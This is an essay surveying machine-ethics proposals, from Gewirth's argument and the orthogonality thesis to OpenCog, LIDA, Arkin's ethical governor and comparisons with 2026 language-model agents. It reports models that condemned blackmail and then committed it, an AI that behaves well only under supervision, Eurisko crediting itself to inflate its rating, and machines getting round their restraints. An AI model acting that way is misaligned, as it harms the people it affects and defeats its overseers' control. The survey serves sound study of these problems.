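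A machine that calculates the digits of pi needs electricity and freedom from interference. If Gewirth is right, it must claim a right to what it needs, and must then accept that people have a right to what they need, because an agent that claims such a right for itself and denies it to others contradicts itself.

Kornai reasoned that an AGI would be at least as rational and autonomous as a human being, so Gewirth's argument would bind it at least as firmly. He thought that no physical barrier could hold such a machine and that any guarantee would have to be mathematical. The guarantee he sought would rule out some of the worst outcomes but would not ensure good ones, and it depended on a formal demonstration that the argument is conclusive.

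Critics usually deny the fourth step. Alasdair MacIntyre, among others, objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player needs to protect her king, but she does not believe that her opponent has a duty to spare it. She can also recognize that her opponent has the same need and attack anyway without contradiction. Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent who thinks others may take away everything it needs has stopped treating its own purposes as good. The chess example suggests otherwise, because the player values winning and resists every attack without thinking the attacks are wrong. A formal proof would not settle the matter, because it would rely on a premise that critics reject.

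Even if the argument is sound, a machine could accept a moral rule and still break it. In the blackmail experiment by Lynch and colleagues, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Kornai could answer that such systems are inconsistent and so not rational in the sense he had in mind. That may be right, but people would still have to survive the period in which machines were powerful and inconsistent.

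### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

Nick Bostrom presented the **orthogonality thesis** in 2012 as a warning against assuming that wisdom comes with intelligence. He held that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could in principle have "more or less any final goal". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something the agent wants for its own sake.

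"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. *David Chalmers' “The Singularity”*, a summary of the philosopher's paper, explains that if Hume was wrong and Kant was right, the more rational a machine is, the better its values will be. Bostrom argued that his thesis does not depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a machine might have a desire that outweighs them or become extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

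Bostrom also argued that even if objective moral facts exist, and anyone who fully grasps them wants to act on them, a machine could plan very well yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in some deep sense but could still be an excellent planner.

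If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a superintelligence will be good, and Kornai's conclusion holds only for machines that are rational in the fuller sense that Gewirth requires. The thesis does not refute Waser's main argument, because Waser allowed the machine any final goal and claimed that cooperation would help to achieve it. The objection from unequal power does count against that argument. The thesis also does not show that a bad superintelligence is likely, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Goertzel's Interdependency Thesis rests on this distinction. Bostrom also noted that the thesis does not make it easy to give a machine a goal that respects humans.

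Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for danger from AI relies on two meanings of intelligence. On their reading, the claim that AI will become superintelligent concerns *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only the ability to achieve given goals. A mind with the full range could presumably also ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. They conclude that the standard argument for extinction risk fails, though AI with only the narrower ability could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. The distinction is fair, but a mind that can question a goal may still keep it, just as a person can understand every argument against eating meat and still eat it.

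In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung similarly expects that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement. He also gives tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning. Designers can use the same reinforcement learning method with very different rewards, for example to train one program to diagnose disease and another to sell cigarettes. Making the method more powerful improves both programs.

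## Teaching a machine morality in stages

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj thought an AGI could learn good values much as a child does, from people who spend time with it and in an order that suits what it already understands. The AGI Conference lists their paper for the 2008 Memphis workshop as "Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems". In 2002, Goertzel had already proposed instilling values through both explicit programming and teaching by experience, and choosing values likely to survive the system's later changes to itself.

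### Where the stages come from

The proposal draws on four psychologists. Jean Piaget described how children's thinking develops, from handling objects to reasoning about concrete cases and then about abstract ones. Lawrence Kohlberg worked in the same tradition and extended the study of moral thinking well beyond Piaget's first formulations, as Crain explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985).

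Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning on three levels. At the lowest level, people think about avoiding punishment and then about their own interests. At the middle level, they think about what others expect and then about law and order, and at the highest, about social contracts and then universal principles. *EMNLP* (2025), which profiles language models in the role of teachers, puts the lowest level at ages up to 9, the middle at 9 to 15, and the highest from 15 onwards.

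Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that this scheme measured justice and neglected care for particular people. William Perry studied how college students stop expecting every question to have one right answer and learn to judge claims in context.

Goertzel and Bugaj combined these theories into four stages, which Goertzel and Pitt set out in tables in 2012. Each stage requires a certain kind of thinking. The last kind, added to Piaget's list, is reflexive thinking, in which a mind examines and revises itself.

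| Stage | Thinking it needs | What a system at this stage can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Shows empathy now and then, but has no consistent regard for other people's rights, intentions or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | Follows the Golden Rule (treat others as you would like them to treat you) with the help of custom, has a basic grasp of fairness and law, and feels for those who resemble it or whose situation it knows |
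| Mature | Formal | Works its principles into a coherent system, extends empathy to unfamiliar people by reasoning, and decides when not to act on empathy |
| Enlightened | Reflexive | Gives up moral certainty, judges case by case, allows for its own bias, and stays open to changing its deepest beliefs |

The conventional stage includes rebels as well as conformists, because someone who systematically disobeys the law still uses it as a reference point. Part of reaching the enlightened stage is understanding that nobody can stay there all the time, so the system has to monitor itself for relapses.

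### One hammer, four responses

Suppose an AI controls a character in a virtual village. The character is building a bridge with the village's only hammer, and a human player, Ana, needs the hammer to mend her roof before it rains.

At the pre-ethical stage, the AI may give Ana the hammer because she looks upset, then snatch it back an hour later. It doesn't base either act on a view of what she is owed.

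At the conventional stage, the machine proposes that they take ten-minute turns, as the other villagers do. It keeps to the rule and expects Ana to do the same. But its own character never gets wet, so it does not see why rain should matter, and it refuses when Ana asks to go out of turn.

A mature system infers that rain would ruin Ana's belongings, even though it has never experienced such a loss. It looks for a rule everyone could accept and proposes that urgent jobs go first, with the lost time made up later. It also limits its empathy and doesn't give the hammer to whoever complains loudest.

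An enlightened system would also check whether it tends to regard its own bridge as urgent. If Ana gave it a good reason to think the new rule was unfair, it would revise the rule. If the village had a custom against lending tools to newcomers, the system would consider the custom's purpose before deciding whether to break it.

### Inference and simulation

Goertzel and Bugaj held that a mind gets past childish ethics only by combining logical inference with simulation. It uses inference to derive conclusions from principles and facts, which is the side of morality that Kohlberg studied. It uses simulation to model what another person perceives and feels, which is closer to Gilligan's concern.

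Neither ability is enough by itself. With only inference, the AI can apply the rule about turns, but it cannot discover that ten minutes before the rain are worth more to Ana than to itself. With only simulation, it registers Ana's distress and then that of the next player who wants the hammer, and has no way to choose between them. *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, a chapter by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) with Bugaj and Pitt, warns that formal reasoning makes new kinds of cruelty possible, such as "I'm torturing you for your own good". Goertzel and Pitt later widened the requirement from these two abilities to six, one for each type of memory in OpenCog.

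The argument shows that a moral agent needs both abilities, but an agent with both may still be bad. A successful swindler reasons well and knows how the victim feels. *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), the proceedings of the Memphis conference, contains an unintended example. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues had built Eddie, a four-year-old boy in the virtual world Second Life who could reason about his own beliefs and reach the same conclusions as human children of that age. They hoped this kind of theory of mind would produce characters able to "predict and manipulate the behavior of even human players". Whether such a character helped or cheated the players would depend on its motives.

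### The lessons

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to use teaching to give an AI a motive to behave morally. Human players would teach it in a shared game world, and it would start with a bias towards seeking their approval. If it grabbed a hammer, for example, the teacher would reproach it and explain why. It would also watch the teacher deal with other people and AIs, and notice which of them the teacher praised or scolded.

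Practice comes before theory because an AI that has never shared anything has no experience to connect with a lecture on justice, so it could repeat the words but not use them. Once it has shared tools and seen quarrels over them, the teacher can move on to thought experiments ("What would Ana do if the hammer broke?") and then to general principles. Lessons would take place in every game world and robot body available to the AI, until it had enough varied memories to pick out what they had in common.

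Teachers also have to follow their own rules. In the earlier essay *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel expected the first AGIs to learn largely by imitation, as people do. A teacher who preaches sharing but hoards tools is therefore teaching the AI to hoard. Goertzel and Pitt thought a teacher's apparent lapses could be useful if the AI asks about them. For example, if the teacher refuses to lend a hammer to a player who broke the last one, explaining the refusal helps the AI learn when the sharing rule has exceptions.

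For the same reason, Bugaj and Goertzel rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to obey human orders. People would not accept such a law for themselves, so a robot that learns by imitation would be learning from slave-owners. They proposed five tests of conduct that apply to people and machines alike:

- You would be glad to see others copy the action in a similar situation.
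- Others can understand the principle behind it.
- You have seen many examples of the principle in practice.
- You would be happy for the principle to become a universal law, as Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative requires.
- Your principles fit together logically.

No agent can pass all five tests at once. Taken literally, the first would forbid parents from wiping a baby's bottom, because they do not want the baby to wipe theirs. Under the second, adults could treat a two-year-old only according to principles that a two-year-old can understand. Bugaj and Goertzel concluded that moral judgement consists largely of balancing such tests in context, and that an AI could learn to do this only by sharing experiences with people.

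Goertzel and Pitt also suggested having many players teach the machine at once, giving more weight to feedback from players whom others accept socially. One rough measure would be how often people return to a player for another conversation. They admitted that this was hard to measure. It also risks confusing goodness with popularity, since people may keep returning to a charming bully.

### How much of it existed

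Part of the method was working by 2008, though for another purpose. In the Memphis proceedings, Goertzel, Pennachin and six colleagues described how they taught behaviours to artificial animals in Second Life. To teach an animal to fetch a ball, for example, the teacher first demonstrates fetching. The software generates candidate procedures and estimates how good each is by comparing it with the demonstrations. It then tries some of them, and the teacher rewards the better attempts and corrects others while they are under way. The software keeps searching for procedures that score higher.

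A human teacher used example, reward and correction to teach animals in a virtual world to fetch a ball. But this task has no moral content, and the animals did not use language, so the teacher could not give them reasons.

The ethical part was still a plan in 2012. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they intended to have players teach OpenCog's game characters. The characters' motives at the time included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, none of which Goertzel and Pitt had chosen to promote friendliness. They reported no system that had moved from one stage to the next. In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel still expected experiments with early systems to settle which top-level goals an advanced OpenCog should have. The stages were designed for a system that did not yet exist, so arguments about them have to rest on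 comparisons with children and, since then, with other kinds of AI.

### Does the comparison with children hold?

Psychologists dispute stage theories of moral development even for humans. Kohlberg based his original stages on interviews with boys. Critics doubt that everyone goes through the same stages in the same order, or that a person who argues from universal principles is morally more advanced than one who argues from loyalty or care.

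Goertzel and Bugaj answered part of this criticism by including Gilligan. They could add that a teacher of machines needs only a useful order of lessons, whether or not children follow it. That is a good defence of teaching practice before principles. It is less convincing for the highest stage, the enlightened one, which combines Kant's imperative, compassion for all sentient beings and the belief that the individual self is partly an illusion. Someone who rejects that last belief would see this as a different morality rather than the next stage of their own.

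Goertzel and Pitt themselves noted that the machine also lacks a child's body and family. They traced human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to the way people synchronize their breathing. An AI in a game world or a metal body has neither, and they saw no reason to expect good results from copying human motivation into it, so they preferred to give it explicit goals.

The AI's built-in wish for approval is meant to replace a child's dependence, but it is a weaker bond. A child cannot decide to stop needing food and comfort, while a later version of the AI's software might lack the wish its designers wrote into it. Wanting approval is also different from wanting to deserve it. A machine without the moral readiness that Scott Alexander attributed to children might learn only which actions get it scolded.

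### After the lessons end

An AI that behaves well only under supervision can pass every lesson. Suppose a teacher thinks it equally likely that the AI is sincere and that it is pretending. If a pretender never slips, 1,000 faultless lessons leave the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent. If a pretender slips in one lesson out of 100 on average, 200 faultless lessons raise the chance to about 88 per cent. Faultless lessons therefore become weaker evidence of sincerity as the AI becomes more capable.

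A teacher probably could not rely on an AI mistaking a virtual schoolroom for the real world. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent system, often suspected that it was being tested, although this does not mean that it was pretending.

Bugaj and Goertzel had two answers. They wanted to build only AGIs that could convey their states of mind to people, so that teachers could judge them by more than their behaviour. They also thought the most durable ethics would be one the AI found convincing on reflection, because the AI would then have little incentive to try alternatives. They expected an intelligent system to argue its way out of a crude list of prohibitions. Their argument explains why teachers should give reasons, but it assumes that good reasons for people are also good reasons for a mind with different needs. Kornai's argument had the same difficulty.

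A hard takeoff could end the schooling early. Bugaj and Goertzel considered three cases:

- If engineers cap the system's intelligence near the human level, ordinary training and experience are enough.
- If intelligence rises slowly, teachers can carry on as it rises.
- If it rises suddenly, the AI must have a full set of ethical abilities before anyone gives it free access to hardware and its own code.

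Goertzel and Pitt therefore advised teaching a capped version of an AGI first, and thought only a "truly irresponsible" team would skip this step. They also thought an AGI should have a strong built-in motive to consult people while it modifies itself, which would slow the self-modification.

The advice is sound, but how a machine behaves while its intelligence is capped is weak evidence of how it would behave without the cap. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that nobody can easily predict what greater intelligence would do to a human-like system of motives. If the theory of stages is right, the problem is worse, because values change as a mind develops. According to the 2014 chapter, five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults would each collectively want different things. A machine that began its takeoff at the conventional stage might therefore keep the morality of a ten-year-old.

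A system at the enlightened stage is open to changing its deepest beliefs. The Singularity Institute feared such systems because a change could as easily be for the worse. But a system that never changes those beliefs, like the one GOLEM was meant to produce, cannot mature. Goertzel wanted both moral growth and stable goals, and the stages do not specify which should take priority when the two conflict.

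### Moral tests for language models

Developers train today's language models in nearly the reverse of the order that Goertzel and Bugaj recommended. The models are first trained on text that includes Kant, Kohlberg and the standard dilemmas, and only later rewarded for their own behaviour. They can discuss theories of justice without ever having had to share anything.

Researchers have since given such models tests based on Kohlberg's work. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) describes three of the tests. In the Moral Judgment Interview, people explain their decisions about dilemmas, and an assessor assigns the explanations to one of the six stages. The best-known dilemma concerns Heinz, a man who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. Two people may both say he should steal it, but one who argues that a life outweighs property scores higher than one who argues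 that Heinz would miss his wife.

The Defining Issues Test replaces the interview with multiple choice. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used it on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering. For each dilemma, the model assesses 12 ready-made considerations. The four highest-ranked considerations usually earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the score is the percentage of points that go to considerations of principle. If considerations of this kind rank first and third, the score for that dilemma is (4 + 2) ÷ 10, or 60 per cent. Low scores are generally associated with self-interest, middling ones with social convention, and high ones with universal rights and principles.

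The test only requires respondents to recognise principled considerations. A model that has read thousands of essays on ethics may do so easily, just as a student can pick out the answer the examiner wants. The Moral Competence Test is somewhat harder to pass this way, because respondents rate arguments on both sides of a dilemma and are scored on whether they apply the same principles across different cases.

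*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked the models to estimate what percentage of their difficult moral decisions fell at each of Kohlberg's stages. The answers were self-reports, and nobody had observed the decisions. The study also gave the models Heinz's dilemma and others. Several at first declined to endorse any action, so the researchers pressed them to choose. A model can therefore analyze a dilemma fluently and still avoid making the decision it calls for.

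*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses Kohlberg's stages more cautiously. Most human answers fall at stage 4, law and order, and very few at stage 6. The study takes this pattern as a baseline and treats a systematic departure from it as a sign of something other than human-like development. It leaves open whether the models really reason morally, because behavioural tests alone cannot settle that. A model that gave mostly stage 6 answers might reason better about morality than the people it learned from, or it might have learned which phrases people admire.

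None of these tests measures conduct. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks whether artificial systems can respond aptly to the ethically relevant features of a situation, a stricter standard than explaining those features when asked. Models have fallen short of it in experiments. Some called blackmail unethical and then committed it, and teams of agents neglected to test the sepsis program.

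The blackmail cases resemble the failure that Goertzel and Pitt had warned of, in which a system can state a moral principle but does not apply it. The cases do not show that teaching moral lessons in the right order would have prevented this, since the models may have lacked the motive to apply the principle rather than the experience. Researchers could test the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same moral lessons, one in developmental order and the other in random order, and comparing how they act in situations that nobody has labelled as ethical.

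## Building ethics into a cognitive architecture

A machine that has learned a moral lesson must also recall it at the right moment and let it affect the decision. Several researchers at the AGI conferences therefore tried to build ethics into the **cognitive architecture**, the design for a whole mind that specifies how memory, attention, reasoning and motivation interact. They thought good behaviour comes from many parts working together and that no single final goal or list of rules can produce it.

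Wallach, Franklin and Allen stated this claim most fully in their 2010 paper *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They argued that a machine could make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision, and that moral judgement does not come from one or two special ones. They distinguished a top-down approach, which starts from an ethical theory such as Kant's and works out how to program it, from a bottom-up approach, which relies on learning or evolution. They expected that moral machines would eventually need both.

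If the claim is right, a machine with excellent goals can still hurt someone it fails to notice, so designers must also make sure it notices what matters. Suppose an armed robot guards a road, and its commander orders it to destroy a parked truck full of ammunition at once. A woman is selling fruit beside the truck. Four designs from these years would handle the order differently.

### OpenCog: six kinds of memory

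Goertzel and Pitt matched each type of memory in OpenCog with an ethical skill, and argued that a mature mind should balance all six.

| Type of memory | Ethical skill | What it could contribute at the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a case by similar earlier ones | The robot recalls a strike that injured someone nearby |
| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Mirroring what another person feels | It responds to the woman's fear |
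| Declarative (facts and principles) | Reasoning about right and wrong | It infers that the explosion would reach her |
| Procedural (how to do things) | Doing right by habit | It clears the area before firing, as it did in training |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Considering ethics at the right time | It looks for people around the truck before aiming |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing its own goals, including when ends justify means | It weighs the order against the woman's safety |

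The skills depend on each other. A robot that never looks around the truck has no information to reason from, however good its principles are.

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the system to have a few stable top goals and derive its subgoals from them. These goals would govern much of its activity, but OpenCog also allowed spontaneous behaviour, which the system could check for likely harm to its goals. One top goal would be to understand the others better, so that the system could balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them.

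To make a goal hard to remove, they suggested embedding it in a network of related concepts. "Protect people", for example, might be linked to injury, fear and rescue. If someone deleted the goal, the linked concepts might still push the system in much the same direction. They hoped that learned patterns of attention would also fade slowly and so resist unethical replacements, although bad habits would fade just as slowly.

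The version that existed in 2012 was much simpler. It controlled characters in a virtual world, using the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. In Psi, an agent has several **demands**, such as energy, certainty and the company of others, and tries to keep each one near a target level. The further a demand is from its target, the stronger the urge to satisfy it. The agent also considers its chance of success. In a simplified version of the theory, the strength of a motive is the urge multiplied by that chance.

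Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot's urge to win its commander's approval is 0.6, and that obeying has a 90 per cent chance of winning it. The motive to obey is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Suppose the designers have also added a demand to protect people, with an urge of 0.8. The robot thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of keeping the woman safe, because another robot may fire anyway, so the motive to protect her is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The robot fires because obeying is more likely to succeed, even though its urge to protect her is stronger.

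Goertzel and Pitt saw that socially responsible demands would have to temper the basic ones, and suggested ranking all the demands by importance. If protecting people always came first, the robot would hold fire whatever the levels of its other demands. But a robot with this strict ranking might never do anything except protect people, since there is nearly always someone it could make slightly safer.

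### LIDA: an argument inside the machine

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA from IDA, a working program that found new postings for United States sailors. LIDA's design follows global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised mental processes run at once and compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to all the others.

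LIDA repeats a cycle that takes about 300 milliseconds. The cycles overlap, so a human-like mind would complete five to ten per second.

1. The agent recognises objects, relations and feelings in what it senses.
2. It combines these with memories to build a model of its situation.
3. Small programs called codelets gather parts of the model into coalitions, which compete for attention.
4. The winning coalition goes out to the whole system.
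5. This broadcast activates possible actions that suit the situation, and the agent selects one and carries it out.

Feelings provide all of LIDA's motivation. Each has a positive or negative value. A strong feeling helps a coalition win attention and makes the actions linked to it more or less likely.

Most decisions take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar moral problem takes many. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an office worker who wants to copy the company's expensive Photoshop program onto a home computer. A *proposer* codelet brings the idea to attention, which starts a timer. Because the agent's memory links copying with stealing, an *objector* codelet brings up the rule "thou shalt not steal", which stops and resets the timer. A *supporter* codelet then brings up the fact that most of the use would be for work, and the timer starts again. If it runs out before another objection,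 the agent will almost certainly copy the program.

The agent also learns from such episodes. If the rule comes up often enough, the agent forms the concept "don't copy software without a licence" and attaches negative feelings to it. In future, the concept can block the proposal before an argument begins. After the agent acts, another codelet compares the result with what it expected, which makes the same choice more or less likely next time.

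Each codelet loses some strength whenever it wins attention, and the timer gets shorter at each restart, to keep the argument from going on forever. The shrinking timer could be dangerous in the truck example. Suppose it starts at 2 seconds and shortens by a fifth at each restart. After four restarts it lasts only about 0.8 seconds, so an objection that takes a second to form comes too late. Wallach and colleagues accepted that time pressure could force a decision before the agent had dealt with every objection.

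The robot also has to notice the woman before any objector can raise an objection on her behalf. Wallach and colleagues wrote that LIDA still needed codelets sensitive to morally relevant information, such as the faces and voices of people whom its actions affect. The robot's feelings might even put her at a disadvantage, because an agent can develop negative feelings toward anyone outside its own group. If the robot has had bad experiences with local people, an objection on her behalf may start out weaker.

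Wallach and colleagues called LIDA "morally neutral" and said a LIDA agent could act on a strong impulse without considering anyone else's needs. LIDA therefore shows how a machine could take moral considerations into account, but gives it no particular reason to do so.

### Waser: emotions the machine cannot edit

In his AGI-10 paper, Mark Waser proposed a hierarchy that runs from an abstract, unchanging top goal down to reflexive "sensations, emotions, and attentional effects". The lower levels would keep a machine's behaviour reasonably correct even if the machine was immature, uncertain, faulty or sabotaged. A clever argument might persuade such a robot that it should fire a weapon, but it would still have a reflexive aversion to doing so.

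In 2014, Waser argued that consequences ultimately decide whether an action is right, but that nobody can predict them reliably, so it is often necessary to follow rules instead. In people, many of these rules are emotions such as guilt and shame, which act before conscious reasoning and which people cannot simply switch off. People are also good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. Waser therefore wanted a machine to have emotions that could overrule its calculations and that the machine could not change.

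Waser proposed measuring morality by estimating how an action affects other people's ability to pursue seven common subgoals, including survival, self-improvement and community. The average effect of a type of action would help show whether that type was normally acceptable.

Suppose the robot calculates that destroying the truck will save two people and kill one. In past cases, firing near a bystander led to a net loss of half a life on average, because robots tended to overestimate the danger. The emotion associated with this record would block the shot. Not firing is right if the robot has overestimated the danger again, but wrong if someone is about to drive the truck into a crowded market.

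The average also depends on how the machine describes the action. "Firing near a bystander" may have a bad record and "destroying enemy ammunition" a good one, even though both can describe the same act. A machine whose goals favored firing could choose the second description.

### Arkin and Bringsjord: explicit rules

Ronald Arkin's robots would have had their limits in writing. At AGI-08, Arkin (2008), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, set out a formal scheme for adding ethical control to an existing robot architecture. The abstract of the full report, which appears in FoAM's *robot ethics*, lists four parts:

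- A check that suppresses an unethical action after the robot has proposed it, which Arkin called the ethical governor.
- Behaviours with ethical limits built in from the start.
- Emotion-like functions that change the robot's later behaviour if it has acted unethically.
- An adviser that helps to identify who is responsible for using the robot, and tells the operators.

The emotion-like functions bring Arkin closer to Waser than the word "rules" suggests, but the governor controls whether this shot goes ahead. It allows lethal force only if some rule requires it and no rule forbids it. The commander's order creates the requirement, so only a prohibition could protect the woman. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but they allow an attack that endangers civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The robot could therefore kill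 her while applying the rules correctly, if the ammunition is important enough.

It could also apply them to the wrong facts. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner depends on the robot to turn its raw perceptions into morally relevant details. If the robot mistakes the woman for a fighter, the governor will approve the shot. Arkin did not claim to have solved these problems. The report's conclusion, which Bruce Schneier's blog reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), calls the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

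Selmer Bringsjord's title at AGI-09, "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All", warned that a robot can follow rules without being ethical, but he did not want to give up rules. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) had asked how people could know in advance, from reasons in plain English, that robots would always behave correctly. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) answered in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that a robot should do only what it can prove permissible under a code that people have chosen. The proof would use deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. A computer could check each step, and people could read the reasons.

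Such a robot would not fire at the truck until it had found a proof. If it ran out of time, it would do nothing, which is safe if the truck is parked but disastrous if the truck is already heading for the market.

The code itself could be faulty. Suppose it contains the rules "fire when ordered" and "never endanger a civilian". At the truck, the robot has a duty to fire and a duty not to fire. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including that firing is permissible. The designers would have to foresee the conflict and either rank the rules or write in exceptions. Bringsjord nonetheless kept to the approach, and a decade after AGI-09 he and Giancola were still recommending logic as protection from machines that are powerful, autonomous and intelligent, in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019).

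### Could the machine remove its restraints?

All four designs assume that the parts that restrain the machine will stay in place. Waser described an early program, Eurisko, that evaded the parts that judged it. Built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in the early 1980s, Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and rated how useful they were. One rule quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, 999. Lenat's team found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules could reach all of its code, including any safeguard there. Lenat finally put a small section of code where the rest of the program could not change it.

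Waser applies the same remedy to a whole mind by making its emotions uneditable. He noted that Yudkowsky did not believe sealing off the goal system would work in the long term. The machine could leave its own emotions alone and build a second machine without them, as Omohundro had warned. It might also get round them by accident as it learns. Suppose guilt arises when the robot recognises "harm to a person", and the robot gradually narrows its idea of a person. The protected code is intact, but harming the fruit seller no longer triggers guilt. If the designers lock the definition as well, the robot cannot correct it when it turns out to be wrong. Goertzel's GOLEM has the same difficulty with its fixed Goal Evaluator.

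Arkin's governor is probably the easiest part of the robot to remove, because it is a separate check between the robot's decisions and its weapons. OpenCog's ethics would be harder to remove, since they would be spread over six kinds of memory. But engineers can test a separate governor by giving it a thousand proposed strikes and counting its mistakes, while they have no comparable way to test whether ethics spread over a whole mind are still intact.

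People can also remove a robot's ethical restraints. *The Robots of Deon* (A Philosopher's Blog, 2026) points out that a military robot's ethics are only code, so a commander could switch off some or all of the limits. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) ran three experiments and found it remarkably easy to turn an ethical robot into an unethical one. A robot that can work out how to keep someone safe has most of the abilities it needs to work out how to hurt them. In CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, Bringsjord said he worried about people making machines do evil things as well as about machines doing so by themselves.

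Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that limiting AI by constraining its behaviour was misguided. They wanted engineers to build systems that maximise what humans value. A machine whose goals matched human values would have no reason to remove its restraints, but its designers would first have to specify those values.

### Do human-like motives help?

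Waser and Goertzel disagreed about how closely a machine's motives should resemble a person's. Waser preferred a fairly human-like design but admitted that it could bring human failings with it. He also warned that the resemblance might hide dangers that people never face because they can't rewrite their own brains.

Goertzel and Pitt recommended that AGI designs move away from human motivation. They argued that people are not consistently ethical and often abuse great power when nobody supervises them. Someone who could outwit the rest of humanity might stop behaving ethically altogether. Human goals are also vague. People drop them, pursue several that conflict, and may be wrong about which one they are following. If an AGI had explicit goals, its designers could at least inspect them, although Goertzel and Pitt accepted that the AGI might not always act on them.

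They also stated the main argument against their view, that human brains are known to support moderately ethical behaviour while other designs are not. Their practice did not entirely match their advice, since they used Psi, a theory of human motivation, in OpenCog.

A more recent forum post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes three ways in which human-like motives could fail in an AGI:

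- It might care about the wrong group of beings. The guard robot, for instance, might be devoted to its own unit and indifferent to the fruit seller.
- Motives such as honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power, which would not exist between people and a superintelligence.
- Its desire for particular results might eventually overwhelm its desire to act well.

The point about power is also the main objection to Waser's belief that intelligent machines would converge on ethics. Emotions that the machine cannot edit would partly answer this objection, because they would restrain the machine even when nobody could punish it.

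There was very little evidence from working systems that could have helped settle the disagreement. Wallach and colleagues had designed LIDA's moral deliberation without a complete system to run it on, and said that the only way to find out how well such a system would make moral judgments was to build and test one. They described the few existing programs with some moral sensitivity as rudimentary. Goertzel and Pitt mainly studied how their characters' demands affected one another. Arkin's group went further and tested a prototype of the governor in simulated missions, but these tests could not show whether the rules it applied were good enough.

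### OpenCog, LIDA and the agents of 2026

In 2009, Goertzel told Wallach and colleagues that scientists could complete an AGI within ten years if they had enough money. OpenCog did not become one, and in the 2020s Goertzel and his collaborators rebuilt it as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language called MeTTa and a design that lets neural networks work alongside logical reasoning. LIDA remained a research model. Franklin's group released software for building LIDA agents and continued to extend the theory. Franklin died in 2023. None of the leading AI systems of 2026 descends from either project.

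Today's agents built on language models have some of the parts that designers of cognitive architectures wanted from 2008 to 2012. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, which gives them a simple form of episodic memory. Developers also run separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

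The classifiers are the closest match to an earlier design, Arkin's governor. Both inspect what another system is about to do and can stop it, and neither needs that system to have good motives. Both can also be deceived by a misleading description of the situation, and whoever runs the system can turn them off. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it without the classifier.

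The resemblance is weaker inside the model. Designers of OpenCog or LIDA could point to the part that held a goal or a feeling. In a language model, the same billions of numbers encode grammar, knowledge and whatever values the model has, so engineers have no separate set of moral emotions to seal off. A model usually cannot rewrite these numbers while it works, which gives it some of the protection that Waser wanted, but only until someone trains it again.

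Language models also deliberate differently from LIDA. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and the text can look like LIDA's exchange between proposers and objectors. But an objection in LIDA stops the timer, which directly affects whether the agent acts, and a language model has no such mechanism. In the blackmail experiments, some models wrote down the moral objection and then went ahead with the blackmail.

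The teams of agents that neglected to test the sepsis program had a different problem, which fits Goertzel and Pitt's category of attentional memory. The agents could reason about harm to patients but did not always look for it. This supports the view that ethics depends on more than goals and principles. The remedies that worked best, though, changed the organisation around the agents rather than the agents themselves.

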